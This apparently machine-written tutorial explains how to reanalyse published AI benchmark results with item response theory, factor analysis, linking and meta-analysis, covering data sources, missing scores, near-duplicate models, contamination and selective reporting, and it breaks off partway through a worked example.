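# Reanalysing existing AI evaluation results with item response theory, factor analysis and meta-analysis

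## What reanalysis of evaluation results means

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Developers and outside testers run AI models on benchmarks and publish the share of answers each model got right, and leaderboards rank the models by that share. Reanalysis means fitting a statistical model to these existing results, without running new tests, to estimate things the published averages do not show, such as how hard each question was or how likely a two-point lead is to reappear in a second run. Most of the methods come from psychometrics, the branch of psychology concerned with measuring people's abilities and traits.

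### Five models, six items

The table below shows invented results for five models on six questions, three from an arithmetic benchmark and three from a chemistry benchmark. A 1 means a right answer and a 0 means a wrong one.

| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Arithmetic (1–3) | Chemistry (4–6) | All six |
|--|--|--|--|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 33% | 67% |
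| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 33% | 67% | 50% |
| E | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 67% | 0% | 33% |

An *item* is one question or task with its own scored answer, and this example has six. The *response matrix* is the block of 1s and 0s, with one row per model and one column per item. Averaging the items within each benchmark gives the *score matrix*, with one row per model and one column per benchmark (the arithmetic and chemistry columns). A typical leaderboard shows only the figure on the far right.

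C and D tie on that figure, but their rows are very different. C passed the three items that most models passed. D failed item 2, which even E passed, and was the only model to pass item 6. Perhaps D knows some chemistry and little arithmetic, or it guessed well, or items 5 and 6 had leaked into its training data. The answer key for item 6 may also be wrong, in which case the other four models were right. Someone who sees only the two scores of 50% has no reason to look for any of these explanations.

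Without D, the rows form a staircase, in which each model passes every item that the next one down passes, plus one more. One score per model then describes the results completely, since anyone who knows that B scored four can write out B's row. As for the items, every model passed item 1, so it doesn't help rank them. Only D passed item 6, and D got two of the other items right, while the four models that failed item 6 averaged three and a half. Stronger models should do better on a sound question. With five models, this is just one strange row and proves nothing about the item, but the same pattern across several hundred models would be a good reason to check the answer key.

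In *Making Sense of Item Response Theory in Machine Learning*, Martínez-Plumed, Prudêncio and colleagues (2016) make the same point about classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories. If a tenth of the classifiers get a case right, they may be the best tenth, which makes the case hard but informative, or a random tenth, which suggests noise. The average error on the case is the same either way.

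Analysts want to estimate the *latent ability* behind each row, written θ, which they can't observe directly and have to infer from the pattern of results. Whether C and D get different values of θ depends on the statistical model. In the simplest, the Rasch model, a total over the same items already contains all the information about ability, so C and D tie again. More flexible models let some items count for more than others, so they can give C and D different values. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Conclusion*, the last chapter of an online textbook on measuring AI, treats the choice of model as a choice about what one is willing to assume, which seems right. Reanalysis therefore does not automatically improve on a plain total.

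In real data, ability estimates can rank test-takers very differently from the percentage of items they got right. Lalor, Wu and Yu (2016), in *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory*, showed crowd workers pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. There were two sets of 90 pairs, one easier and one harder, with close to 1,000 usable workers for each. People with the same number of right answers often got different ability estimates because they had missed different items, and some people got lower estimates than others who had fewer right answers. Lalor and colleagues then scored a neural network on the same scale. It got 96.5% of the easier "follows from" items right, which put it at about the 45th percentile of the crowd. It got 78.9% on the harder "contradicts" items, but that put it at the 96th percentile.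 The accuracies cover more items than the ability estimates do, so they don't correspond exactly.

Real response matrices are bigger and messier than the invented one. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, an earlier chapter of the textbook, lists one of 48 models by 12,257 items for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and one of 134 by 500 for SWE-bench Verified, in which systems repair real software faults. Each row in the second matrix is a model together with its scaffold, the software that lets it search files and run commands, so any θ estimated from it partly reflects the scaffold. Matrix entries can also be fractional or missing. Truong, Goodman and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Measurement Science Roadmap* that a single table of every model against every benchmark would be mostly empty, because nobody runs every model on every benchmark.

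### What each method takes in and gives back

Which method an analyst can use depends mostly on how much of the record has survived.

*Item response theory* (IRT) needs the most detailed data of the three methods, the response matrix. It estimates each model's ability, θ, along with each item's difficulty and usually its discrimination, which is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. Ability and difficulty are on the same scale, and the chance of a right answer rises as the model's ability increases relative to the item's difficulty.

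*Factor analysis* can work from the score matrix alone. It takes in the correlations among benchmarks and gives back a smaller number of factors, which are latent variables that would account for those correlations, together with loadings that say how strongly each benchmark is tied to each factor. If nearly all the benchmarks load positively on one factor, that is a general factor. The invented table shows how fragile this can be with few models. Across all five, the correlation between arithmetic and chemistry is −0.28; leave out D and it is +0.52. One row decides whether the two benchmarks seem to share an ability or to pull against each other. (IRT and factor analysis are closer relatives than their names suggest. Frederic Lord, one of the founders of IRT, showed in 1952 that if a single normally distributed trait lies behind a set of right-or-wrong items, factor analysis of suitable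 correlations among them yields an item response model.)

*Linking* places benchmarks that have some models in common on a single scale. Suppose a sixth model, F, was never run on the six-item test, but F, A and B were all run on another benchmark. If F did as well as A there, and clearly better than B, an analyst can place F near A on the first test's scale too. This inference depends on A and B having results on both tests. If the two tests shared no models or items, the analyst would have no basis for linking their scales.

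*Meta-analysis* needs only the effects that papers have published and some measure of their precision, not a matrix. Suppose three papers report that a way of phrasing prompts raises accuracy by 2, 6 and 10 percentage points, with standard errors (the typical size of the sampling error) of 1, 2 and 4. The plain average gain is 6 points. Weighting each result by its precision gives about 3, because the smallest gain has the smallest standard error. A meta-analyst then asks whether the three results differ by more than sampling error would produce, and if so, why.

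### Reliability and construct validity

*Reliability* is the degree to which a result would repeat. In the invented table, one item is worth 17 percentage points, and one wrong answer by B on item 4 would have put it level with C and D. But "repeat" can mean several things. A tester might run the same model again and get different answers because the model samples its words at random. They might also reword the prompt, have another judge mark the answers, or write six new items of the same kind. A ranking that holds when the same model is run again may not hold on new items. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, warned in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) that the usual ways of reporting benchmark results may conflate different notions of performance and misestimate the uncertainty.

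In *Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative*, Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues (2021) found that IRT ranks systems somewhat more consistently than plain accuracy does. They used the leaderboard of SQuAD 2.0, a test of answering questions about short passages. They drew two samples of questions with no overlap, ranked the systems on each, and measured how well the two rankings agreed, once using accuracy and once using IRT ability. The IRT rankings agreed better at every sample size, most clearly when the samples were small, though Rodriguez and colleagues describe the gain as modest. Accuracy is already fairly steady with several thousand questions, so the reliability argument for IRT is strongest where testing is expensive and questions are few.

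*Construct validity* is the degree to which a score reflects the ability it is named after (the "construct"). In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) explains that people care about a model's score on a set of mathematics problems only because they want to know whether it can do mathematics, for example before letting it file their taxes. A model that has memorised the answers will score 100% on every run, so its score is perfectly reliable but doesn't measure mathematical ability. A score can't be valid without being reliable, because a number that varies randomly from run to run can't reflect a stable ability.

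Old results hold some evidence about validity. When Lalor and colleagues analysed responses to their sentence pairs, which the field had been scoring as one task, the responses split into three factors, one for each possible answer. Recognising a contradiction and recognising that one sentence follows from another were statistically different abilities, and overall accuracy had been averaging them. For the harder "follows from" items, a model with one ability did not fit the responses, and a model with two gave a pattern that Lalor and colleagues could not interpret. These items could be shown to share little beyond their label, and the researchers dropped the whole group.

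Evidence of this kind can count against the claim that a benchmark measures what its name says, but it has much more trouble establishing that claim. Items that all load on a single factor might all test reasoning, or they might all reward the same trick with multiple-choice options, and the correlations would look the same either way. The Stanford textbook calls validity the hard part and says no purely statistical procedure can settle it, because that also takes knowledge of the subject and a theory of the ability in question. That theory is often missing. Truong and colleagues cite a 2025 review of 445 language-model benchmarks in which about 22% did not define what they measured, which leaves nothing to check their scores against.

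Steadier rankings on SQuAD are useful, but the systems at the top of question-answering leaderboards often got there partly by learning statistical quirks of the data, as Rodriguez and colleagues note. Two samples of SQuAD questions will share those quirks, so the rankings they produce could agree very well without accurately measuring question-answering ability.

### From school tests to AI models

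Reliability and the general factor both date from 1904, when the English psychologist Charles Spearman published an article on each. The article on reliability split an observed score into a true score and an error, and used parallel versions of a test to estimate the size of the error. In the other, *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (Spearman, 1904), he concluded that quite different mental abilities must all share some common element, because earlier researchers had reported sizeable correlations between them. Psychologists have argued ever since about what that element is.

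IRT came half a century later, from educational testing. Lord set out much of the theory in the early 1950s at the Educational Testing Service, the American organisation behind many admissions tests. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published the one-parameter model, now called the Rasch model, in 1960, and the statistician Allan Birnbaum developed the logistic curves that most analysts now use. IRT was useful in practice because it estimates the difficulty of questions separately from the ability of the people who answered them, so testers can compare two students who took different versions of an exam. Fitting a curve for every question at once took a lot of computing power for the time, and few large testing programmes used IRT before the 1980s, though almost all of them do now.

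The use of IRT in machine learning picked up in 2016. That year, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues treated 128 classifiers as the test takers and the individual cases in a dataset as the items. They also added seven artificial classifiers, including one that was always right, one that was always wrong and three that guessed, and found that these made the estimates harder to interpret. Their 2019 follow-up set out a full procedure for applying IRT to machine learning experiments, and *Data vs classifiers, who wins?* (2021) describes it as the most complete treatment of the subject at that time. Lalor and colleagues, also writing in 2016, believed they were the first to apply IRT to language processing, but Rodriguez and colleagues list a 2013 study that used it on machine translation contests.

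Lalor and colleagues estimated item properties from people's answers, which they had to collect 90 at a time. A θ of 1.2 on their scale means 1.2 standard deviations above the average crowd worker. Rodriguez and colleagues instead used AI systems' answers, and their study is reanalysis in the full sense because the leaderboard already held the data, 1.9 million responses by 161 systems to 11,873 questions. This changes the meaning of θ, since a high θ here means that a system did well compared with the other systems that happened to enter.

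The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) used a one-parameter version of item response theory (IRT) to put 35 models on a single scale when it evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. Its later assessment of another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, included an appendix on IRT. CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

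Lalor and colleagues had about a thousand people answer 90 items, which is roughly the kind of data IRT was designed for. The more recent MMLU-Pro matrix has 48 models and more than 12,000 items. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes this as typical of AI benchmarks, which have fewer test takers than human exams and far more items. It adds that the models' abilities may cluster instead of spreading out as human abilities would. Standard IRT also assumes that test takers respond independently of one another. Lalor's online participants come close to meeting this assumption, but the 128 classifiers of 2016 did not, since many were the same technique with different settings. Today's leaderboards don't meet it either, because many entries are retrained copies of a few base models.

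## Gathering results and making them comparable

### Public sources

Item-level work usually starts with the Open LLM Leaderboard. Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly released models, launched it in 2023 after one of its teams tried to reproduce other developers' published scores. This was nearly impossible, according to Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, because the scores came without code and mostly relied on prompts or settings chosen to favour the model. Hugging Face therefore gave every model the same questions in the same order. The leaderboard covered more than 11,000 models, according to the company's *OpenEvals*. Its *Open LLM Leaderboard Archive* holds the first version's results, including detailed files for individual models. The second version began in June 2024 with six new benchmarks. The summary table for this version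 has about 4,580 rows, and Hugging Face also stores detailed files with about 43,200 rows per model. The last of these files date from March 2025, when burtenshaw announced on the company's site that the leaderboard had been retired.

HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) comes from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). Its leaderboards include every request and response (Stanford CRFM, *HELM Arabic*, 2025), so an analyst can mark the answers again under a different rule. According to systems-analysis.ru's *HELM Benchmark*, HELM went into maintenance mode on 1 June 2026, which means that the raw results stay public but CRFM plans no new evaluations for the official leaderboards.

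Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, still updates its collection. It runs some benchmarks itself with consistent settings and takes other scores from official leaderboards and primary sources. Anyone can download the data and reuse it with credit. The part used for Epoch's capability index covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models, according to its *Included benchmarks*. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and the services that host them, also publishes scores from its own runs and was still ranking new models in November 2026.

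All these sources use different formats. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) offers a common schema (a fixed set of fields for recording a result) and a shared repository of results in that form. Each record describes one run, including who did it, the model, the settings and the scoring rule. An optional second file holds the item-level answers. By May 2026 the repository had more than 200,000 average scores, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, and contributors can keep adding to it. But the schema can't supply details that the original testers left out. Averaged over the 31 source formats, only 23% of records give the temperature (which controls how random a model's answers are) and only 3% give the model's size.

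Two other collections focus on item-level data. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) introduces OpenEval, which contains more than 10.7 million responses by 444 models to over 160,000 items. The number of models per dataset ranges from 11 to 252. Stanford AIMS Lab has gathered 84 benchmarks, 69 of them with full response matrices. Results that exist only in papers must also be extracted, because papers have no common machine-readable format.

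Item-level results are scarcest for the newest models, because the Open LLM Leaderboard and HELM have stopped adding new models, while Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis mainly provide averages. An analyst who needs item-level results will often have to use older models, or openly released ones that anyone can run again.

### Items or averages

Item-level results are worth collecting where they exist, because an analyst can average them into a benchmark score but can't recover them from that score. Analysts also need them to find wrong answer keys or leaked questions. Average scores are available for far more commercial models and are enough for factor analysis and linking.

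Combining items from several benchmarks also changes how much each benchmark counts. A widely used matrix from the first Open LLM Leaderboard has 395 models and 28,659 items. Almost half of the items (14,042) come from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and under 5% (1,319) come from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The leaderboard weighted its six benchmarks equally. A ranking by total right answers across the matrix will depend mostly on MMLU, so every item needs to keep its benchmark label.

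### What counts as one test taker

The test taker is usually just the model in a knowledge quiz, but on agent benchmarks it is the model plus its scaffold. Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, has 128 such combinations from 42 models and 31 scaffolds.

A scaffold's effect on scores can depend on the model, so an analyst can't always correct for it by subtracting a fixed number of points. Batzner and colleagues found that on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing research results, replacing one scaffold with another raised accuracy substantially for one version of Claude Opus and lowered it for another. It is safer to give each combination of model and scaffold its own row. A comparison of models alone should use scaffolds that all of them ran with.

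A model's token budget, the amount of text it may produce while working on an answer, also affects whether results are comparable. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated almost equal capabilities for Claude Opus 4 (2.26 on their scale) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2.22). But Opus 4 had a thinking budget of 16,000 tokens and 3.7 Sonnet had 64,000, so the estimates don't show how the models would compare on equal budgets.

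Even a model's name may not identify it, because companies update models without changing their names. Stanford AIMS Lab cites a study in which GPT-4's accuracy on certain tasks fell from 84% to 51% within three months. A row that combines results from both versions doesn't accurately describe either one, so each row needs to be labelled with the exact version or the test date.

### Prompts, repeated samples and partial credit

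The 84 benchmarks in the Stanford collection yield 120 datasets, because testers often scored models on the same items under several conditions. BigCodeBench, a programming test, has one version in which the model completes code and another in which it follows instructions. Results from the two versions belong in separate matrices, or in one matrix that records the condition. An analyst who must choose one result per model should fix the rule beforehand. Taking the result from each model's best prompt favours the models that people have tested most often.

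Repeated attempts at an item are best recorded as two counts, the number of correct answers and the number of attempts. Suppose a model answers an item correctly in 6 of 10 attempts. Rounding that to 1 makes it look the same as 10 out of 10, and recording it as 60% loses the number of attempts, which determines how precise the figure is. Entering the attempts as ten separate items is worse, because ten attempts at one question carry much less information about general ability than answers to ten different questions would.

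Partial-credit scores can stay as fractions if the statistical model accepts them. Converting them to right or wrong requires a cut-off, which affects the items' estimated difficulty. The Stanford collection has four versions of MLE-bench, a set of machine learning competitions, including one that records only whether the system beat the median entry. An item may be easy under that rule but very hard under one that requires a medal. Running the analysis with more than one cut-off is worthwhile because it shows whether the conclusions change.

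### Empty cells

Ho and colleagues took 1,324 scores from Epoch AI's collection, for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scores covered about 19% of the 6,802 possible model-benchmark pairs, an average of 7.4 scores per model. If they were scattered at random, two models would typically share only one or two benchmarks, and a direct comparison would rest on those alone.

Plain averages can go badly wrong in such a table. Here are invented scores for four models, each missing one of three benchmarks:

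| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Average of available scores |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| P | – | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Q | 95% | 70% | – | 82.5% |
| R | 85% | 55% | – | 70% |
| S | – | 65% | 25% | 45% |

All four models were tested on Medium, where they rank P, Q, S, R. Their average scores rank them Q, R, P, S. P beat R by 25 points on Medium, the only benchmark they share, but R's average is 10 points higher because R was also tested on an easy benchmark and P on a hard one. Two-thirds of the cells in this table are filled, a much larger share than in the real one.

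Comparing the models on Medium alone removes the problem but discards half the scores. We could instead estimate the missing scores, but adding a fixed number of points can produce impossible results. Q and R scored an average of 27.5 points higher on Easy than on Medium, and adding that to P's Medium score predicts 107.5% on Easy. Linking methods avoid this by using curves that flatten out near 0% and 100%.

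The cells are also not missing at random, meaning that a cell's chance of being empty is related to the score it would have held. Stanford AIMS Lab gives four common reasons for gaps: the model is older than the items, testing it costs too much, it can't be run locally, or nobody ran it because they expected it to do poorly. In LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems, 88.8% of the cells are filled, and the rest are empty because testers gave older models only the first 713 or 880 of its 1,055 problems. Sorting the rows by release date would reveal this kind of gap, but gaps left because someone expected a poor score are much harder to detect.

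Ho and colleagues dropped every model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. This makes the remaining estimates more stable, and their results stayed very similar when they varied the rule. However, the scores are still not missing at random. The researchers expect their method to somewhat overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models had yet scored well on them.

### Near-copies

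Leaderboards include merged, compressed and retrained versions of the same base models. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard. They warn that treating such near-copies as independent makes estimates look too precise and biases them towards the largest model families. Information about who contributed a model accounted for about 9% of the variance in scores, more than its architecture did.

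Among the five invented models from the previous section, arithmetic and chemistry scores correlated at −0.28, largely because of model D. If D's developer uploaded four more copies that gave identical answers, the correlation would become −0.60. Under a standard test, the chance of unrelated abilities producing a correlation at least as strong as the one observed would fall from about 65% to about 9%, even though the copies add no new information.

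Near-copies show up as pairs of rows with almost the same right and wrong answers, but a pair can look alike on one benchmark and quite different on another. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) found that the correlations between five retrained versions of one small Qwen model were 0.94 on MMLU and 0.40 on GSM8K. Retraining apparently changed the models' arithmetic but had little effect on their knowledge.

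An analyst can keep one model per family, give each family the same total weight, or remove one model from any pair whose answers correlate too strongly. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026), for example, uses 114 models chosen so that no pair correlates at 0.8 or more. Filtering by correlation works even when developers don't disclose how their models are related, but it may also discard unrelated models that happen to do badly on the same items.

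### Mixed test setups and contamination

Testers have reported MMLU scores of 63.7 and 48.8 for LLaMA 65B. Batzner and colleagues trace the gap to different evaluation harnesses, the programs that give a model the questions and mark its answers. Their repository keeps both scores, and the analyst chooses which to use. Averaging them would give a number that neither setup produced.

Mismatches are easiest to find when two runs cover the same model and items. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on fourteen HELM benchmarks and compared the results item by item. On one benchmark, the official record had empty answers from the model Pythia, all marked zero, while the new run had real answers with low but non-zero scores. On another, the two runs had drawn different examples from the same source because rows had changed order during processing. Comparing only average scores would have hidden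 both faults. Published leaderboards can also contain errors that are corrected later. Stanford CRFM posted a correction in June 2026 for a bug in the first version of HELM Arabic, so analysts should record which version of a dataset they downloaded.

Contamination means that benchmark questions, or close copies of them, got into a model's training data. Hugging Face replaced the Open LLM Leaderboard's first set of benchmarks partly for this reason, singling out GSM8K and TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Contamination and real progress both raise a model's average score, but item dates make contamination easier to spot. LiveCodeBench takes its problems from ongoing contests, so an analyst can compare a model's results on problems from before and after its training data ended. A sharp drop at that date is suspicious, but if models with later cut-offs drop at the same point, the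 newer problems may simply be harder.

### Selective reporting

Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking visitors to choose between two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the Arena let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the one they liked. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. The Arena had also quietly removed 205 of 243 public models, though its official list of retired models had only 47. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, which competes on the Arena.

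Choosing the highest-scoring of 27 equally good versions inflates the score by about two standard errors on average, if their errors are independent. Sibling models make many of the same errors, so the real inflation is smaller, about 0.6 standard errors if the scores correlate at 0.9.

Outsiders rarely know how many versions of a model a company tried. Yang and Chen therefore calculate how many hidden versions would be enough to remove the statistical support for a published lead, assuming a given correlation between the versions. For the model in third place on the first Open LLM Leaderboard, three were enough. Of 394 gaps between neighbouring models, 391 were too small to count as evidence even if no company had selected its best version.

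A selected score usually looks like any other in the data, though sometimes you can tell from the name. The Llama 4 entry on the Arena was a version customised to please human judges, and Willison (2025) quotes a statement in which the Arena said Meta should have made this clearer. The Arena has since released the full history of its published leaderboards, which helps to trace models that later disappeared but doesn't include scores that were never published. Comparing a developer's own score with an independent one is a useful check where both exist, and Every Eval Ever has a field for who ran each test.

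### A checklist for a usable dataset

- Each row names an exact model version, its scaffold, its token budget and the test date.
- Each item keeps its benchmark label, benchmark version and, if possible, publication date.
- Prompt, harness and scoring rule are the same down each column, or the dataset records where they differ.
- Repeated attempts appear as successes out of attempts, and partial credit in its original form.
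- Empty cells stay empty, never zero, with the reason for the gap if anyone knows it.
- Every pair of benchmarks to be compared has models in common, directly or through other benchmarks.
- Model families carry labels, and someone has searched the rows for near-copies.
- Duplicate runs follow a rule chosen before looking at the scores.
- Developers' own results are marked as such.
- The raw download is saved, with its date and licence, along with the code that turned it into a matrix.

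## Fitting an item response model and checking the fit

An analyst with a clean response matrix first chooses a formula for the probability that a given model answers a given item correctly. Software then estimates the model abilities and item properties that best account for the observed 1s and 0s. The analyst must also check whether the formula fits the data well enough for those estimates to be meaningful.

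### From one parameter to four

The simplest formula is the one-parameter logistic, or 1PL, which is another name for the Rasch model:

P = σ(θ − b)

P is the chance of a right answer, θ is the model's ability and b is the item's difficulty. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. The chance of a right answer is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 73% when ability is one unit higher, 88% when it is two units higher, and 27% when it is one unit lower. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 2.7 on every item.

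The 1PL assumes that the chance of success rises equally steeply for every item. The two-parameter version, the 2PL, gives each item its own discrimination, a:

P = σ(a(θ − b))

If a model's ability goes from one unit below an item's difficulty to one unit above it, its chance of success rises from 38% to 62% when the item's discrimination, a, is 0.5, and from 12% to 88% when a is 2.

A model that knows nothing can still guess a multiple-choice answer, so the 3PL adds a floor, c. The 4PL also adds a ceiling, d, because even the best models may fail an item with a wrong answer key. The ceiling goes back to a 1981 report by Barton and Lord, which Land and Bikel cite in their audit of benchmark items. The full formula is

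P = c + (d − c)σ(a(θ − b))

Setting d to 1 gives the 3PL, and setting c to 0 as well gives the 2PL. When c is 0.25 and d is 1, a model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 62.5% chance of answering correctly, so b is no longer the ability at which that chance is 50%.

Every addition has to be estimated from the same column of answers. The table uses the MMLU-Pro matrix of 48 models by 12,257 items.

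| Formula | Item parameters to estimate | Answers that determine the newest parameter |
|--|--|--|
| 1PL | 12,257 | Those of all 48 models |
| 2PL | 24,514 | Mostly those of models on either side of the item's difficulty |
| 3PL | 36,771 | Those of models far below the item |
| 4PL | 49,028 | Those of models far above the item |

Estimating the floor, c, takes data from many models because usually only a few have abilities far below any one item's difficulty. Suppose six do, and each has a 25% chance of guessing right. About a third of the time, either none of the six or at least half of them will get the item right, so the estimated floor could be 0, or 0.5 or more. Setting c to the chance rate, such as 0.25 for four options, is usually safer and needs no data. Even that can be wrong if weak models often give no readable answer and so score below chance.

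With very few models, even the 2PL can fail. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) tried to fit it to results from 15 models. The program had not converged after two million function evaluations, and the ability estimates ranged from −15.9 to 11.1, whereas most abilities usually fall between about −3 and 3. The researchers had restrained the discriminations, so the program inflated the abilities and difficulties instead. They cite a common recommendation of at least 200 test takers for a stable 2PL.

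Adding parameters nearly always improves a model's fit to the data used to fit it, so the improvement has to be large enough to justify them. *CalibratedRubric* (2026) divides the gain in log-likelihood by the number of extra parameters. The 2PL is better by the Akaike criterion (AIC) if the result exceeds 1. It is better by the stricter Bayesian criterion (BIC) only if the result exceeds half the natural logarithm of the number of observations.

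The AIC and BIC can disagree on real data. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, tested about 100 open models on two translated benchmarks: MGSM, with 250 school mathematics problems in each of 11 languages, and Global MMLU, with 400 knowledge questions in each of seven. They split Global MMLU by subject and fitted the 1PL, 2PL and 3PL separately to each of the 53 resulting matrices. On MGSM, the 2PL improved the average log-likelihood by 0.037 per answer. It adds roughly one parameter per item, so the gain per parameter is 0.037 times the 102 models, or about 3.8. This is above the AIC's threshold but below the BIC's, which is about 5.1 if every answer counts as an observation. If each model counts as one observation, the BIC's threshold drops to 2.3 and the 2PL is better by both criteria. On Global MMLU, the gain is about 5.5 per parameter,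 so the 2PL is better by both criteria whichever way observations are counted.

### Fixing the origin and the unit

Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty changes none of the 1PL's predictions, because they depend only on the gap between ability and difficulty. Under the 2PL, an analyst can also double all the abilities and difficulties and halve all the discriminations without changing the predictions. These versions fit any data equally well, so the analyst has to choose an origin and a unit by convention. Analysts usually set the mean ability of the models in the calibration set to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. Some instead fix the average difficulty of the items or use a few reference models.

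A model's ability estimate therefore depends on which other models are in the analysis. Suppose a model has an ability of 1.0, and the analyst adds many weak models, which lowers the average from 0 to −0.5 and raises the standard deviation to 1.25. The model's ability is now (1.0 + 0.5)/1.25 = 1.2, although its answers are the same. It also makes no sense to call a model with θ = 2 "twice as able" as one with θ = 1, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary.

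A third ambiguity is direction. If discriminations can be negative, reversing the signs of all the abilities, difficulties and discriminations leaves every prediction unchanged but ranks the best model last. Most programs avoid this by requiring the discrimination *a* to be positive. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Qu, Heng and colleagues, 2026) proves that the order of the abilities and the order of the discriminations are then fixed, provided that the models are not all equally able and at least one item discriminates between them.

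Notation also varies between papers. Qu and colleagues write the 2PL as aθ + b inside the logistic function, so a high b means an easy item. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, multiply the discrimination by 1.702, an old convention that makes the logistic curve close to the cumulative normal curve. A discrimination of 1 in their formula equals 1.702 in the plain 2PL.

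The choice between the 1PL and the 2PL also affects what a one-unit difference in θ means. Under the 1PL, a one-unit gap between two AI models multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same amount on every item, while under the 2PL that amount depends on the item's discrimination. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, another chapter of the textbook, describes a long dispute over which approach is better. One side holds that only the Rasch model gives a true scale and that analysts should remove items that don't fit it. The other side objects that removing those items discards information about which items discriminate. The second position seems more practical for ranking AI models, but it gives less reason to treat equal gaps in θ as equal differences in ability.

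### When the ranking differs from a plain total

If every model answered every item, the 1PL ranks them exactly as their totals do. Let S be the number of items a model got right. As θ changes, the part of its log-likelihood that matters is

θS − Σ log(1 + e^(θ − b))

where the sum runs over all the items. Setting the slope of this expression to zero gives

S = ΣP

The estimated ability, θ, is therefore the value at which the expected number of right answers equals the actual number. The expected number rises with ability, so a higher total always gives a higher θ, and equal totals give the same θ.

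When all the models have answered the same items, a 1PL is mathematically guaranteed to preserve their ranking, so checking the ranking is a common but weak test of fit. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* reports that its 1PL preserved the ranking perfectly and treats this as a validation. The result shows that the program worked, but it would be the same if the 1PL described the data badly.

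The 1PL becomes useful when cells are missing. Suppose two models each got 7 out of 10 right, one on items that all have a difficulty of −1 and the other on items that all have a difficulty of 1. A model's estimated ability is then b + ln(7/3), where b is the difficulty of its items. This gives −0.15 for the first model and 1.85 for the second. These estimates can be compared only if the difficulties of both sets of items are already on the same scale.

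The θ scale also stretches differences in accuracy near 0% and 100%. On items of equal difficulty, going from 50% to 55% correct raises θ by 0.20 and the odds of a right answer by about a fifth, while going from 90% to 95% raises θ by 0.75 and more than doubles the odds.

Under the 2PL, the ranking depends on a weighted total, to which each right answer adds the item's discrimination. In the invented table of five models, C and D each got three items right. Suppose the arithmetic items (1 to 3) have a discrimination of 1.5 and the chemistry items (4 to 6) have 0.5. C's weighted total is then 4.5 and D's is 2.5. E got two items right but scores 3.0, so it ranks above D.

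Difficulty doesn't enter into these weights, so D gets no extra credit for being the only model to pass item 6. When all models answer the same items, the 2PL gives equal credit for an easy item and a hard one with the same discrimination. The 3PL does treat them differently, because a right answer counts for less when the model was probably guessing. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) lists among the advantages of IRT that a right answer to an easy item affects the ability estimate differently from a right answer to a hard one, which is true in its adaptive tests because models answer different items.

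### How much an item tells us

Item information measures how much one answer narrows down a model's ability. For the 2PL it is

I = a²P(1 − P)

An item with discrimination a = 1.5 gives the most information about a model that has a 50% chance of passing it. The information is then 1.5² × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.56. For a model with a 98% chance, it is only 1.5² × 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.04. If we predicted that the second model would pass, we would be right 98% of the time, so we learn very little from seeing the result.

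If a model's answers are independent given its ability, the information from each item adds up, and the standard error of θ is one divided by the square root of the total. A hundred items like the first one give a standard error of 0.13. A hundred like the second give 0.48, and it would take nearly 1,300 of them to reach 0.13. Saturation increases the standard error in the same way. A benchmark on which the leading models score 98% can still separate weaker models well, but it provides little evidence about which of the leaders is better. Adaptive tests use the same formula to choose a model's next question.

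Guessing also reduces information, because a right answer might just be luck. The 3PL formula, which Dhar and colleagues give, is

I = a²(P − c)²(1 − P) / ((1 − c)²P)

If the item with a = 1.5 has a floor of 0.25, its information drops from 0.56 to 0.34 for a model whose ability equals the item's difficulty. A multiple-choice benchmark would need about two-thirds more such items to measure that model as precisely as a benchmark whose items have no floor.

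### Estimating one model's ability by hand

Once a program has estimated the items' parameters, scoring a new model is easy. Suppose the model gets the first three of these four invented items right and the fourth wrong.

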